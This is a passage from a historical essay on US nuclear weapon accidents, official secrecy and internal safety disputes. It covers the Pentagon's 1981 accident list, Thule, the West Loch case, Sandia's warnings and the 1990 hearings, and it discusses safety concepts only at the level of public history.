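- the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon or radioactive component
- a public hazard, "actual or implied"

This definition classifies accidents by their consequences, so it has no category for an event that came close to a nuclear detonation but did no damage. The Navy's own definition covered a "possible detonation", but the one behind the public list did not. The thirty-odd inadvertent switch operations that a Sandia engineer later mentioned on film would therefore not have counted unless they also caused some other harm. Records of these near misses would have helped an outsider most, because a run of accidents without a nuclear detonation is such weak evidence about the probability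 of one.

The Department gave two examples of events it had removed from the 1968 list. One was a fire at a Titan I missile near Moses Lake, Washington, in 1963, which turned out to be only the accidental firing of a small retrorocket. In the other, a Terrier missile's nuclear warhead came off in January 1966, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Department reclassified that event as a "significant incident". Both decisions look reasonable, but the 1968 list cannot be fully reconciled with the later one. The Department marked twelve entries as carried over, so if Maggelet and Oskins's count of 17 is right, it dropped three more without explaining why.

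Maggelet and Oskins also note that the list omits four accidents in 1962 during launches of Thor missiles from Johnston Island in the Pacific, although the Defense Department had told the press about at least two of them at the time. They do not know why. One possible reason is that the launches were part of a series of nuclear tests, while the Department wrote that its list covered "operational weapons". The omission would then be consistent with the Department's rules, but 32 would still not be the total number of American accidents.

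Five of the 32 entries were new in 1981. Two describe naval aircraft lost at sea with their weapons, and a third gives only "spring 1968" and the Atlantic, followed by "Details remain classified." The Center for Defense Information took this to be the loss of the submarine Scorpion, which sank that May with 99 men. The 1977 summaries, which the Air Force released, contain no Navy accidents, so anyone relying on them would not have known that the Navy had ever lost a nuclear weapon.

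Even the revised list gave the wrong location for one of these losses. According to the version that the Center reprinted in 1981, a Navy patrol aircraft ditched in Puget Sound, the inlet on which Seattle stands, in September 1959. Its anti-submarine weapon, which contained no nuclear material, was never found. In January 1982 the Department issued a corrected page that put the crash in the Pacific, about 100 miles off the coast. The Department had described the list as complete to the best of its knowledge, and it may well have been sincere. But its researchers could use only what the services had recorded, and it acknowledged that early reporting rules had differed between services. The list includes no accidents between November 1950 and March 1956.

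### Goldsboro and Yuba City in the list

In the Goldsboro entry, the Department of Defense reported that the bomber's wing failed, that one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, and that the other broke apart on impact. It also said that the area had no detectable radiation and no hazard. These statements are accurate, but the Department left out two facts that Sandia had known since February 1961. The bomb with the parachute had gone through nearly all of its arming sequence, and one switch had kept it from detonating. The omission came twenty years after the crash and twelve years after a Sandia supervisor had written that the weapon was not safe enough for airborne alert.

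The Department did not mention safety devices in its Goldsboro entry, though it volunteered in four other entries that they had worked. Those entries cover a transport aircraft that burned in Louisiana in 1959, an air defence missile that burned in New Jersey in 1960, the bomber that crashed near Yuba City, California, in March 1961, and a warhead that fell down a missile silo in South Dakota in 1964.

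The assurance that "safety devices worked as designed" was doubtful for the Yuba City crash in California, where the low-voltage battery of one bomb fired despite its new arm/safe switch. The Department could argue that other barriers held and that the high explosive did not go off, but a reader would take the assurance to mean that all the safety devices had worked.

The Center for Defense Information promptly pointed out that the report's Goldsboro entry did not convey how serious the accident might have been, and quoted Ralph Lapp's statement that a single switch had prevented the detonation. But it gave the yield of each bomb as 24 megatons, the same inflated figure as in Lapp's book. The people who understood that the official summary was incomplete had no reliable source for the missing information.

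### Neither confirm nor deny

The Department of Defense treats the location of a nuclear weapon as a military secret and normally neither confirms nor denies that weapons are at any particular place. This policy has to cover sites without weapons too, because if officials denied the presence of weapons wherever there were none, their silence about any other site would effectively confirm that it had them. As a result, the government cannot reassure even people who live beside a base that has never held a nuclear weapon.

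In an accident, officials could make an exception and confirm that weapons were present, depending on the "possibility of public hazard or alarm". The Air Force had done so at Goldsboro, where it immediately told the newspapers that two weapons were on board. But officials did not have to, and the Department acknowledged that in some of the 32 accidents they may not have confirmed the presence of weapons at the time.

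At Damascus, a repairman working in a Titan II silo dropped a heavy wrench socket, which bounced against the missile and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the complex and the surrounding area. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring 21 others. The Center for Defense Information adds that the blast blew off the silo's 740-ton door and threw the warhead 600 feet. The Center thought the warhead had a yield of about nine megatons. The official summary records only that the warhead was recovered intact and caused no contamination.

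During those eight hours, and while the warhead lay outside the silo, the policy gave officials grounds to refuse to say whether there was a warhead at all. It is hard to see what this could have protected, since the only purpose of a Titan II on alert was to deliver a nuclear warhead, and Soviet planners were unlikely to assume otherwise. But people nearby needed the information to decide how far away to go. The Department confirmed the warhead in its list a few months later.

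Damascus was also the only Titan II accident on the list. According to the Center, the Air Force had disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites in three states between 1975 and 1979. In August 1978, an oxidiser leak at a Kansas site had killed two airmen. Most of the 125 accidents may have been trivial, but the Damascus accident also began as a leak, and an outsider would have needed records of all the accidents to estimate how often a leak leads to an explosion.

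The Department also withheld the locations of accidents abroad, citing "diplomatic considerations", except for Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. Its entry for July 1956 describes a bomber sliding off a runway at an "overseas base" into a store of nuclear weapons. The Center identified the base as Lakenheath in eastern England. It reported that the crash killed the four crewmen, whom the official summary does not mention, and that burning fuel threatened three bombs. It also quoted a retired Air Force general who thought that part of eastern England might have become "a desert". He was almost certainly exaggerating, because none of the bombs had a nuclear core and an explosion could have scattered only natural uranium, which is far less dangerous than plutonium. The Center guessed that the unnamed base where a bomber burned in January 1958 was Sidi Slimane. The secret letter of March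 1958, which the National Security Archive published in 2014, supports the guess.

### The bunkers at West Loch

The policy reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over ammunition bunkers on Oahu, Hawaii. In the 1970s the Navy decided to move weapons to West Loch and built 48 earth-covered magazines there. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The Navy instead prepared a shorter assessment, which concluded that the project would have no significant effect and so did not need a full statement. The public part of the assessment did not mention nuclear weapons. In 1978 the Navy also wrote a general statement on storing nuclear weapons, which found no significant hazard but did not discuss any particular site.

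Two local groups, Catholic Action of Hawaii and the Peace Education Project, sued to make the Navy write a statement for West Loch. According to the transcript of the oral argument in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii/Peace Education Project* (1981), their lawyer, Nancy Stearns, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the magazines lay a mile from a flight path to Honolulu's international airport, which had about 250,000 take-offs and landings a year. She cited a Livermore weapons laboratory study that found a crash into a bunker could disperse plutonium and make 100 square miles uninhabitable. She also said the Navy's general statement had described plutonium as harmless outside the body without explaining how a whole population could avoid breathing it in.

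Both sides agreed that the magazines could hold nuclear weapons. Solicitor General Rex Lee, arguing for the government, told the Court that this was not secret because the fencing around such a site reveals it. The Navy kept secret whether it actually stored any there. An appeals court had tried to work around this secrecy by ordering a "hypothetical" statement, in which the Navy would assess the consequences of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without confirming that it did.

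Lee objected that a hypothetical statement would be useless unless it discussed the types of weapon and the amounts of fissile material, which were also secret. The objection is fair for a full assessment, but much of what the plaintiffs wanted to know concerned the airports, and the Navy could have estimated the chance of an aircraft hitting a magazine without revealing anything about its contents.

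In December 1981 all nine justices voted to reverse the appeals court. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion for the Court, which FindLaw reproduces, reasons as follows:

1. The Act has two purposes, to make officials consider the environment and to inform the public. An agency can have the first duty without the second.
2. Congress tied publication to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified information. Whether there are nuclear weapons at West Loch is classified, so the Navy need not publish a statement about storing them.
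3. The Freedom of Information Act does not make agencies write documents they would not otherwise have to write. The hypothetical statement was therefore "a creature of judicial cloth, not legislative cloth".
4. If the Navy does propose to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, the Defense Department's regulations can fairly be read to require a statement for internal use.
5. Building a magazine that could hold nuclear weapons is not in itself a proposal to store them.
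6. A court cannot find out whether the Navy has made such a proposal, because that is the secret. Whether the Navy has complied with the Act is therefore "beyond judicial scrutiny".

For the last step, Rehnquist relied on a nineteenth-century case in which the Court refused to hear a claim about a spy President Lincoln had allegedly hired, because a trial would inevitably have revealed confidential matters.

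With most secret projects, an agency can admit that it has assessed the risks and withhold the assessment. At West Loch the Navy could not admit that a nuclear assessment existed, because that would show that it planned to store nuclear weapons there. Lee told the justices that whether anyone had prepared the document was "the very fact that cannot be disclosed". He argued that the public was protected anyway. If there were no nuclear weapons at West Loch, the plaintiffs had nothing to fear, and if there were, the regulations ensured that officials had considered the danger.

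The second half of that argument depends on officials having followed the regulations and read them correctly, and the justices found weaknesses in it. Justice John Paul Stevens asked what would happen if the Defense Department did not consider nuclear storage near a city to be a major action under the Act. Lee agreed that there would then be no reason to believe anyone would prepare a full statement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked whether the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, would at least see a secret statement. Lee was not certain, and he could not promise that anyone outside the department responsible for the weapons would check its work.

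Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the Court had understated the Navy's remaining obligations. He wrote that the Act makes no exception for secret proposals, and that the regulations direct the military, where feasible, to put classified material in an annex so that it can publish the rest. He also thought the Court did not need to rely on the spy case, because the secrecy exemption was enough to decide the matter. Under his approach, the public still would not have learned whether West Loch held nuclear weapons, but the Court would not have declared the Navy's compliance beyond review.

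The plaintiffs were asking for a procedure and could not have used the Act to ban the weapons. Stearns conceded that the Navy could write a perfect statement, find a serious danger and store the weapons anyway. But a duty to assess risk is worth less when nobody outside the agency can check whether it has done so. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982), a federal court in California applied the precedent to another naval weapons store that year and ruled that it could not examine whether there was any proposal to assess. McCaull, in an environmental law journal of the University of California, Davis, later called the Navy's refusal to discuss nuclear risks in its impact statements illogical and dangerous, and pointed out that Navy officials had openly described some of its battleships as nuclear-armed.

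### The "missing bomb" at Thule

The accidents at Palomares and Thule caused the plutonium contamination that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had predicted in 1958 for sealed-pit weapons. At Palomares, in January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The high explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the United States shipped away some 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. A third bomb landed without exploding. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the Navy recovered it intact after searching for about eighty days. The later claim that a bomb was lying under the sea off Greenland therefore had a precedent.

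On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs caught fire near the American air base at Thule and crashed on the sea ice. American and Danish officials have since maintained that the crash destroyed all four bombs. On 10 November 2008 the BBC's security correspondent, Gordon Corera, reported that one of the bombs had never been accounted for. The World (2013), an American radio programme, carried his account. According to AFP's *US left nuclear weapon buried under Greenland ice* (2008), the evidence was declassified documents and testimony from people involved. Corera also claimed that an underwater survey in the summer of 1968 was a search for parts of a nuclear weapon, and that the United States had hidden this purpose.

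In AFP's *Greenland confirms nuke went missing under ice in 1968* (2008), Greenland's foreign affairs minister said the story was not new, because his government had known for some time that the Americans had not found one of the bombs. He may have been repeating what he had read, since the claim had been public for years. ABC News' *Lost U.S. Nuke Off Greenland Base Site?* (2000) reports that a group of former Thule workers had made it in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, also on the basis of declassified documents.

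Denmark's foreign minister asked the Danish Institute for International Studies to examine the documents. *The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen 2009) concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that there is no bomb, there was no bomb, and they were not looking for a bomb. Christensen found that Corera had worked from 348 documents that the US Energy Department had given him in 2001, and that these included, with some variation, 317 that the department had released in 1994. The BBC's reports used none of the few important additions. Corera and Christensen therefore disagreed about how to interpret papers that had been available in Copenhagen for fourteen years.

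One of them is a report that Strategic Air Command's disaster team wrote six days after the crash. The team had recovered the parachute packs of four weapons, three bottles of tritium (a gas used in the bombs) and parts of three second stages. From this it concluded that the high explosive of "at least three" warheads had detonated on or above the ice. That minimum does not establish that the fourth bomb was missing, because the team had been searching an Arctic debris field in winter darkness for less than a week. The recovery of all four parachute packs suggests that the fourth bomb had broken apart too.

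Christensen read the papers in chronological order because he expected the searchers' interpretation to have changed as they found more. He also checked whether each source had spoken of a bomb or of parts. William Chambers, a former weapon designer at Los Alamos who had once run a team dealing with nuclear accidents, told the BBC that there was disappointment at the failure to return "all of the components". The BBC's unnamed sources said that the Americans had abandoned a weapon. The BBC presented their statement as confirming Chambers's, although a component is not a weapon. A New York Times blog then said Chambers had assumed that nobody else would find "that H-bomb", though he had not mentioned a bomb.

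The distinction between a missing bomb and missing bomb parts matters because the second stage of a hydrogen bomb can explode only if a nuclear explosion in the first stage ignites it. At Thule, the high explosive in the first stages blew them apart without causing a nuclear explosion. The second stage of one weapon seems to have remained unaccounted for after the clean-up, but it could not have detonated without its first stage. The US government also never recovered the second stage of one of the Goldsboro bombs, but that is not a missing bomb in the usual sense. The Danish foreign minister had already drawn much the same distinction in 1987, explaining that the US Air Force had never ruled out that parts of one or several bombs had gone through the ice.

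Christensen's case against an intact bomb is much stronger than the BBC's case for one. He was less certain about the details. Censors had removed so many passages that he had to rely on conjecture in places, and he doubted from the start that documents in this state could give definitive answers. The amount of plutonium in the environment offers another check, since an intact bomb would have kept about a quarter of the total out of it. But the Department of Defense had acknowledged that the crash dispersed an unknown amount of contamination, which limits what this check can prove. Corera's claim about the underwater survey holds up better than his claim about the bomb, provided it means only that the Americans were searching for weapon parts. Christensen accepted that this claim was new to most of the media. But he objected that it rested on a well-known document declassified in 1991, and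 that Corera had apparently not checked the Danish archives before saying that the Americans had not informed Denmark.

Partial release misled readers here because censors, who have to protect weapon design, tend to remove the names and descriptions of components. A reader needs those details to know whether a document concerns a complete bomb, a second stage or a scrap of casing. A reader who finds "missing" beside a blank may well fill it with the most alarming word that fits. Omissions can also make an accident look less serious. In its public summary of Thule, the Department wrote that fire had destroyed the four weapons, but did not mention that their high explosive had detonated. A reader who knew that detonation spreads plutonium over a much larger area than fire would therefore have underestimated how far the contamination spread.

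Danes and Greenlanders also had a good reason to distrust official denials. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* shows that Denmark's prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American nuclear deployments to Greenland, even though Denmark publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory. In 1995 the United States told the Danish government in confidence that it had also kept nuclear weapons on the ground at Thule. *The investigation*, an account of the inquiry that followed, describes how the disclosure shattered public confidence in the government's handling of the matter. The government had probably been right about the four bombs, but it had misled the public about whether the Americans were allowed to bring such weapons to Greenland.

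Christensen's study did not end the argument, and Denmark's defence minister seemed resigned to that in a leaked American diplomatic cable from August 2009, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Foreningen af Strålingsramte Thulearbejdere, the association of Thule workers affected by radiation, published a reply, *Vore Kommentarer til DIIS Rapporten 2009:18*. Its writer, who had managed the Danish trading company's post at Thule, began by pointing out that he, unlike Christensen, had been there when the bomber crashed.

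## The safety warnings of 1974 to 1990 inside the US weapons programme

After the Thule accident, no American nuclear weapon scattered radioactive material in an accident for at least twenty years. During those years, engineers at Sandia concluded that they could not predict how most of the weapons in service would behave in a fire or a crash. They warned the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Newspapers first reported part of the problem in May 1990.

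### Weapons that nobody could predict

The safety criteria of 1968 applied to new designs. The first weapon to meet them in full was a version of the B61 bomb that entered the stockpile in 1977, according to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's secret annual report to the president for 1988 ("surety" covers safety, security and control). Older weapons lacked the full system of strong and weak links that makes a weapon's response to an accident predictable.

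A fire in such a weapon damages all the parts at once. Plastic insulation turns to char, which can conduct electricity, and solder melts and runs. Whether current reaches the detonators depends on the order in which parts fail and where the debris ends up, and both vary from one fire to the next. Without a weak link, an engineer has to rule out every path that current might take to the detonators through a wrecked circuit.

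Brodie's history describes a formal review of the stockpile in the mid-1970s. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the reviewers found that for every weapon, they could not predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation under some accident conditions. Nor could they show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was".

The reviewers concluded that nobody could support any estimate, high or low, of the chance that a weapon would detonate in an accident. They did not conclude that a detonation was likely. The true chance might have been below the limit of one in a million, or thousands of times above it.

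A strict reading of the finding could have justified replacing the whole stockpile. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, it was acceptable to "do more studies" and improve safety gradually as better weapons became available. Experts at Sandia found this "laissez-faire" attitude disturbing. Their concern was justified, because the accident record was too short to settle the question the review had left open.

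An older worry returned in the same years, that one weapon going off by accident might set off others beside it on a bomber or in storage. Engineers called this problem POPCORN. According to the National Security Archive, scientists at Los Alamos considered it in 1960, and a 1975 letter to the Atomic Energy Commission said that "there may be a problem". Technicians did not finish fitting steel plates inside the storage containers of one type of nuclear artillery shell, to stop a detonation from spreading to the next shell, until August 1988.

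### The Fowler letter and the burned board

In the autumn of 1974, Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, signed a letter arguing that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems serious enough that the government should retire or modify them. According to the National Security Archive, Stevens's history describes the response from the Pentagon and the Commission as "mostly delaying actions".

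Sandia's staff also took the argument to officials in person. They brought a board of weapon parts that they had burned and crushed, in what became known as the "burned-board briefing". Defence officials including Donald Cotter, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, "reacted so angrily", in Stevens's words, that "their comments defied reason".

Stevens was a party to these disputes and names people with whom he had running conflicts, so he may be unfair about their tempers. His history carries a warning on its title page that it mostly gives his own view, pending review by the people involved. But his explanation is plausible that the officials were angry because they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. It was a challenge, because the Defense Department had kept these weapons on alert for years and the laboratory responsible for their safety was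 now telling it that nobody had known enough to justify this.

Some warnings did lead to changes. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine-launched missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the Navy's proposed remedy was too weak, and Carl Walske, then the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, agreed with him. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a pay rise. Shay had identified a specific fault that could be fixed, whereas Fowler was reporting on seven weapons at once and proposed rebuilding or scrapping them.

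Stevens also thought that the institutions differed in how long their people stayed. Sandia's engineers spent whole careers on nuclear weapons, whereas officers and Pentagon appointees usually moved on quickly, so an official who asked for another study could expect a successor to deal with the result. But Sandia had its own reasons to keep production moving. Its staff treated the delivery dates in the government's production schedule as absolute, and Stevens wrote with some pride that, to his knowledge, they had never missed one.

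There were plenty of safety studies. Stevens gives separate chapters to a joint stockpile safety study in 1975 and 1976, an improvement study by the Joint Chiefs from 1975 to 1977, and an initiative by Sandia in the autumn of 1977. Sandia's studies identified which weapons the government should retire or modify, and marked four as "time urgent": the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules air defence missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979.

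In the late 1970s, technical groups from both departments came to share Sandia's diagnosis, finding that most of the weapon systems then in the stockpile were unpredictable in abnormal environments. In 1981 the Defense Department publicly assured Americans that none of 32 accidents had produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Its own specialists had already agreed that they could not predict how most of the weapons would behave in another accident.

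### After acceptance in principle

In 1985, six years after the Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations, a presidential task group under Judge William Clark reviewed the management of the weapons programme. It addressed long-standing concerns about the safety of the stockpile, among other matters.

The B53 bomb went into inactive reserve in 1984, which removed most of the danger. The Air Force then decided it needed the bomb on alert, and the government returned it to active status in 1987. The Energy Department started a hurried modification programme that February and finished in October 1988, at least nine years after Sandia had called the problem urgent. By then, the Air Force's B28s on alert were also modified, and it had withdrawn the rest. The last Nike Hercules warheads left the stockpile in 1989, and the departments gave obsolescence as the reason. The departments' stockpile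 list for 1988 does not include the Genie.

The modified B53 had one strong link instead of the modern two, so the new part alone could support a claim of only about one in a thousand, against a limit of one in a million. The departments told the president that neither the B53 nor the B28 met modern safety criteria, even after modification.

Gordon Moe led another review for the Energy Department in 1988. The National Security Archive quotes a departmental panel, apparently Moe's, as finding that attention to safety had "waned". The government responded to these reviews partly by creating committees. The Nuclear Weapons Council, established in 1986, had three members, two from the defence side and one from the Energy Department. After Energy Secretary James Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney received a safety briefing in July 1989, the Council set up a weapon safety committee, almost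 fifteen years after Fowler's letter.

### The SRAM on alert

In 1988 the Air Force kept B-52, B-1 and FB-111 bombers on alert, ready to take off at once and loaded with short-range attack missiles (SRAMs), which carried the W69 warhead. The warheads therefore sat next to large quantities of jet fuel, and an engine fire or a spill could engulf them while the aircraft were still on the ground.

The W69 lacked insensitive high explosive, a modern detonation safety system and a fire-resistant pit, which keeps plutonium contained in a fire. The Departments of Defense and Energy told the president that it was the only weapon on bomber alert without an improved detonation safety system, and that its safety there was "of great interest and concern to both departments". They planned to replace its missile, the SRAM, with the SRAM II, whose W89 warhead had all three features. The first SRAM II was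 due in 1993, and the SRAM was to stay on alert until the replacement was nearly complete, in about 1998.

Stevens, who retired in 1985 but kept consulting for Sandia, devotes a chapter to the SRAM. It describes "evasive actions" by senior officials in both departments, who sidestepped questions about the warhead. The secret reports make the charge more believable because they show that the departments acknowledged the problem and left the missile in place for another decade. But the officials did not conceal the problem from the president, although the report for 1988 is dated September 1989.

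In the next report, *Nuclear Weapons Surety* for 1989, the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy made a more serious admission. After a "conscious reassessment", the Energy Department had concluded that it could "no longer verify" that certain weapon systems met the Defense Department's safety standards, which required "positive measures to prevent" an accidental detonation. The departments had long relied on restrictive operating rules to make up for weak designs. The Energy Department now held that such rules could not fully make up for them, and that it could verify compliance only for a weapon whose response was demonstrably predictable.

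The Nuclear Weapons Council approved a new procedure for weapons designed before the 1968 criteria:

1. The armed service that operates the weapon assesses whether the system meets the standards and explains why.
2. If nobody can verify that it does, and a reasonable modification would not help, the two departments jointly estimate the risk of keeping it, in numbers where possible.
3. The services and the Joint Staff set out the military benefit of keeping it.
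4. The Secretary of Defense decides on the safety rules.

Under this procedure, the government could keep a weapon without claiming it was safe, provided the Secretary judged the risk worth taking. That was a more candid way to reason about old weapons, but people living near the bomber bases did not know that anyone was making this judgement.

The report for 1989 calls the removal of the SRAM "desired" but says that no replacement was available. The Air Force had meanwhile restricted how crews handled the missile, and a joint study was assessing the remaining risk. The departments admitted that progress on the safety deficiencies in general had not been "as rapid as planned or desired".

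### The hearing of 23 May 1990

Senator John Glenn of Ohio had become interested in the SRAM, and Sandia's directors were testifying to Congress. On 23 May 1990 the Washington Post reported safety problems in several warheads, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing the same day.

Energy Department officials acknowledged that several types of warhead had contained faults that could make them burst open and scatter radioactive debris. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*, they also told the senators that all the weapons were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories then contradicted them. Albert Narath of Sandia said, "I personally would like to see the exposure … reduced at this time", referring to the SRAMs on alert bombers. John Nuckolls of Livermore and Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos agreed. John Tuck, the department's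 most senior nuclear weapons official, conceded that the missile would "probably" come off alert.

The table compares the secret reports, as later released, with what the public heard that day.

| Subject | Secret reports for 1988 and 1989 | In public on 23 May 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM warhead (W69) | The only weapon on bomber alert without improved detonation safety; removal "desired" | Energy officials: safe now, but the missile will "probably" leave alert. Laboratory directors: reduce its exposure |
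| Trident warhead (W88) | Its conventional explosive raises a concern about plutonium scatter | Cheney: "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed". Washington Post: a propellant fire could spread debris or even detonate it |
| Artillery shell (W79) | Has modern electrical safety; other details deleted | Washington Post: could burst open if hit hard in a sensitive spot |
| Older weapons in general | The Energy Department can no longer verify that some of them meet safety standards | Energy officials: all the weapons are now safe |

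The last row shows the clearest conflict. The year before the public statement, the Energy Department's reassessment had stopped treating at least some of the older weapons as safe merely because they had approved safety rules and crews followed them. An official might have defended the statement using that earlier reasoning. A senator who had not read the secret report could not have known that people within the government disagreed about what "safe" meant.

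Cheney, speaking in Brussels, added that the W88 met all current nuclear explosive safety standards. The warhead could meet these standards and still pose the danger the Post described, since no standard set a numerical limit on plutonium dispersal. In their report for 1988, the departments had also asked for more research into how rocket propellant affects the safety of nuclear warheads.

The W79 shows how little even the released reports reveal. Investigators discovered its fault early in 1988. The report for that year describes the shell's electrical safety system and mentions changes to its safety rules "to reflect the field retrofit", but censors removed the end of the entry. Readers therefore cannot tell whether, or how fully, the deleted lines described the fault to the president.

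Nuckolls told reporters that the odds of an accident involving the SRAM were much less than one in 100. The newspaper did not state what period his odds covered, and the 1968 criterion limits a different quantity, the chance of a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened. To estimate the overall risk, a reader would have needed both the frequency of accidents and the chance that one would cause a detonation. The hearing supplied a loose upper limit on the frequency. On the chance of detonation, the newspaper reported only that the faults "almost certainly" would not lead to one, although scientists would not rule it out.

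By the end of 1990, within about seven months of the Post's report, Cheney had permanently banned loading SRAMs on alert B-52s in peacetime. The missile had been due to stay on alert until about 1998. Publicity was probably not the only cause. The departments already wanted the missile off alert, and Tuck described its removal as "the direction in which we're going", but they had not acted while the matter was secret.

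### The case for waiting

The officials who resisted Sandia's warnings had a serious argument about readiness. The Air Force kept bombers on alert so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground, and a missile locked in a storage bunker would have been useless in the first minutes of a war. Brodie acknowledged in writing that as long as the military needed fully assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, nobody could claim "in an absolute sense" that the government took every action to ensure their safety.

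The departments also reported that no weapon had scattered radioactive material since 1968 and that there had been no weapon accidents in 1988 or 1989. But twenty years without scattering is weak evidence of safety, because it is compatible with an average rate of up to about 0.15 such accidents a year, or roughly one every seven years, by the same kind of calculation as for the 32 accidents.

Replacing or modifying weapons took money and factory capacity that could have gone to new warheads. This reasonably explains a delay of some years, but not why the SRAM had to stay on alert in the meantime. Cheney's ban needed no new warhead, and because it covered only peacetime, crews could still load the missile in a crisis. The government could have made the same compromise years earlier. Waiting for the SRAM II would have failed, because President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in September 1991.

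The Energy Department was not always more cautious than the military. Its studies had found that an aircraft crash was about a hundred times more likely to scatter plutonium than an accident on the ground. Yet in 1988 the military flew about 1,000 weapons containing conventional high explosive within the continental United States, and 40% of those movements were for the department, which paid for them. The department then began acquiring enough ground transport to stop flights of plutonium weapons with this type of explosive in its custody by early 1993.

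Some critics outside the government thought the safety effort was disproportionate. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, estimates that the risk of dying in a nuclear weapon accident was roughly a million times smaller than the risk of dying in other kinds of accident. It argues that the real purpose of the drive for safety was to protect jobs and funding in the weapons programme. The laboratories did have an interest in the safety work. In their report for 1988, the departments said that new safety features could enter the stockpile only if underground testing continued, and they used safety to argue for funding a long list of new weapons.

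That interest is a reason to be sceptical when a laboratory proposes a new warhead. It is a poor explanation for the directors' request in May 1990, because taking missiles off aircraft created no work for them. Fowler's letter had also offered retirement as an alternative to modification. A very low average death rate is weak evidence of safety when the danger is mainly one rare and enormous accident, which would not appear in the record until it happened.

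### A history that became secret

Brodie's history of these disputes took 27 years to become public. Stevens's took almost as long, although he had meant it to circulate widely. He drafted it for people in the weapons programme under the lowest restriction, Official Use Only. According to his preface, he realised during review that its level of detail called for a higher classification, so he prepared a shorter version, again marked Official Use Only. Sandia printed it in September 2001, with a notice on the title page against citing or quoting it in a publication without a laboratory director's approval.

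The Energy Department then raised the classification of the shorter version to Secret as well, on the grounds that it contained nuclear weapon information. The National Security Archive accepts that the department had the authority to do this but doubts that the deleted passages are sensitive, because the history originally had a much lower classification. The doubt is reasonable, but an outsider cannot settle the question without reading the deletions. Eric Schlosser had already described the burned-board briefings and the SRAM affair in his 2013 book, where he called Stevens's work the best and most thorough history of nuclear weapons safety.

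The Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published a redacted copy in November 2022, twenty-one years after the history was printed and thirty-two years after the hearing. In it, a senior laboratory safety official says the public should be encouraged to realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The Archive's appeal against the deletions was still pending at the time of publication.

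## Two reviews by cleared experts: the Drell panel and the Kidder reports

Nearly three weeks before the hearing of 23 May 1990, the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists to review the safety of the country's nuclear weapons, after the directors of the weapons laboratories had raised concerns at a House hearing in February. On 3 May the committee's chairman, Les Aspin, and three colleagues wrote to the Energy Secretary, asking him to give the physicists "full access" to his department, its laboratories and any studies under way. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991) reprints their letter. Ray Kidder, a weapon physicist at Livermore, wrote a second review for other members of Congress, who wanted to know whether safer weapons would require more nuclear tests.

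The three physicists were cleared reviewers who did not work for the weapons programme at the time. Kidder's case was unusual because he was checking a claim made by Livermore, his own employer.

### What the Drell panel found

Sidney Drell of Stanford, a long-time government adviser, chaired the panel. He served with John Foster, a former director of Livermore then working in industry, and Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had advised the Reagan administration on strategic weapons. Aspin asked them to examine both certain warheads and the safety standards, and let them decide what they needed to see. They presented their report in December 1990.

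Much of their criticism was about management. The House Armed Services Committee panel was concerned that serious issues known for at least a decade had "remained unattended for so many years". It quoted the Clark group of 1985, which found that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to improve stockpile safety, but the government began modifying weapons only in 1984. For more than three years before October 1990, the Energy Department's senior nuclear weapons post had been vacant or filled by acting officials. The equivalent Pentagon official reported to the Defense Secretary through three layers of management and was also responsible for chemical and biological warfare. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had the modern system of strong and weak links, and only 25% had insensitive high explosive.

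The most worrying technical finding came from better computers, which let designers simulate a warhead's explosion in three dimensions. Until about 1987, they could do so in only two. The new calculations showed that the older ones had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the panel wrote, an accidental nuclear detonation was a greater risk "than previously estimated (and believed)". Officials who had called these weapons safe may have been sincere, but they had relied on calculations that turned out to be wrong. Outsiders could not have discovered the error because they had neither the designs nor the computer codes.

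### The burden of proof

The panel held that in any dispute the government must show that a weapon is safe, "rather than being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe". This rule matters most when too little is known about a weapon's safety. In the 1970s Sandia could not say how unsafe the older weapons were, and under the rule that would have counted against keeping them in service. The panel also wanted the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to be told, before they approved a weapon, if data needed for a sound judgement were missing.

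Taken literally, the rule would ban every nuclear weapon, because the panel accepted that nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million for all contingencies. Someone still has to decide how much proof is enough. The panel asked for experimental data, fault-tree analysis (which traces how separate failures could combine to cause an accident) and "a certain amount of good judgment".

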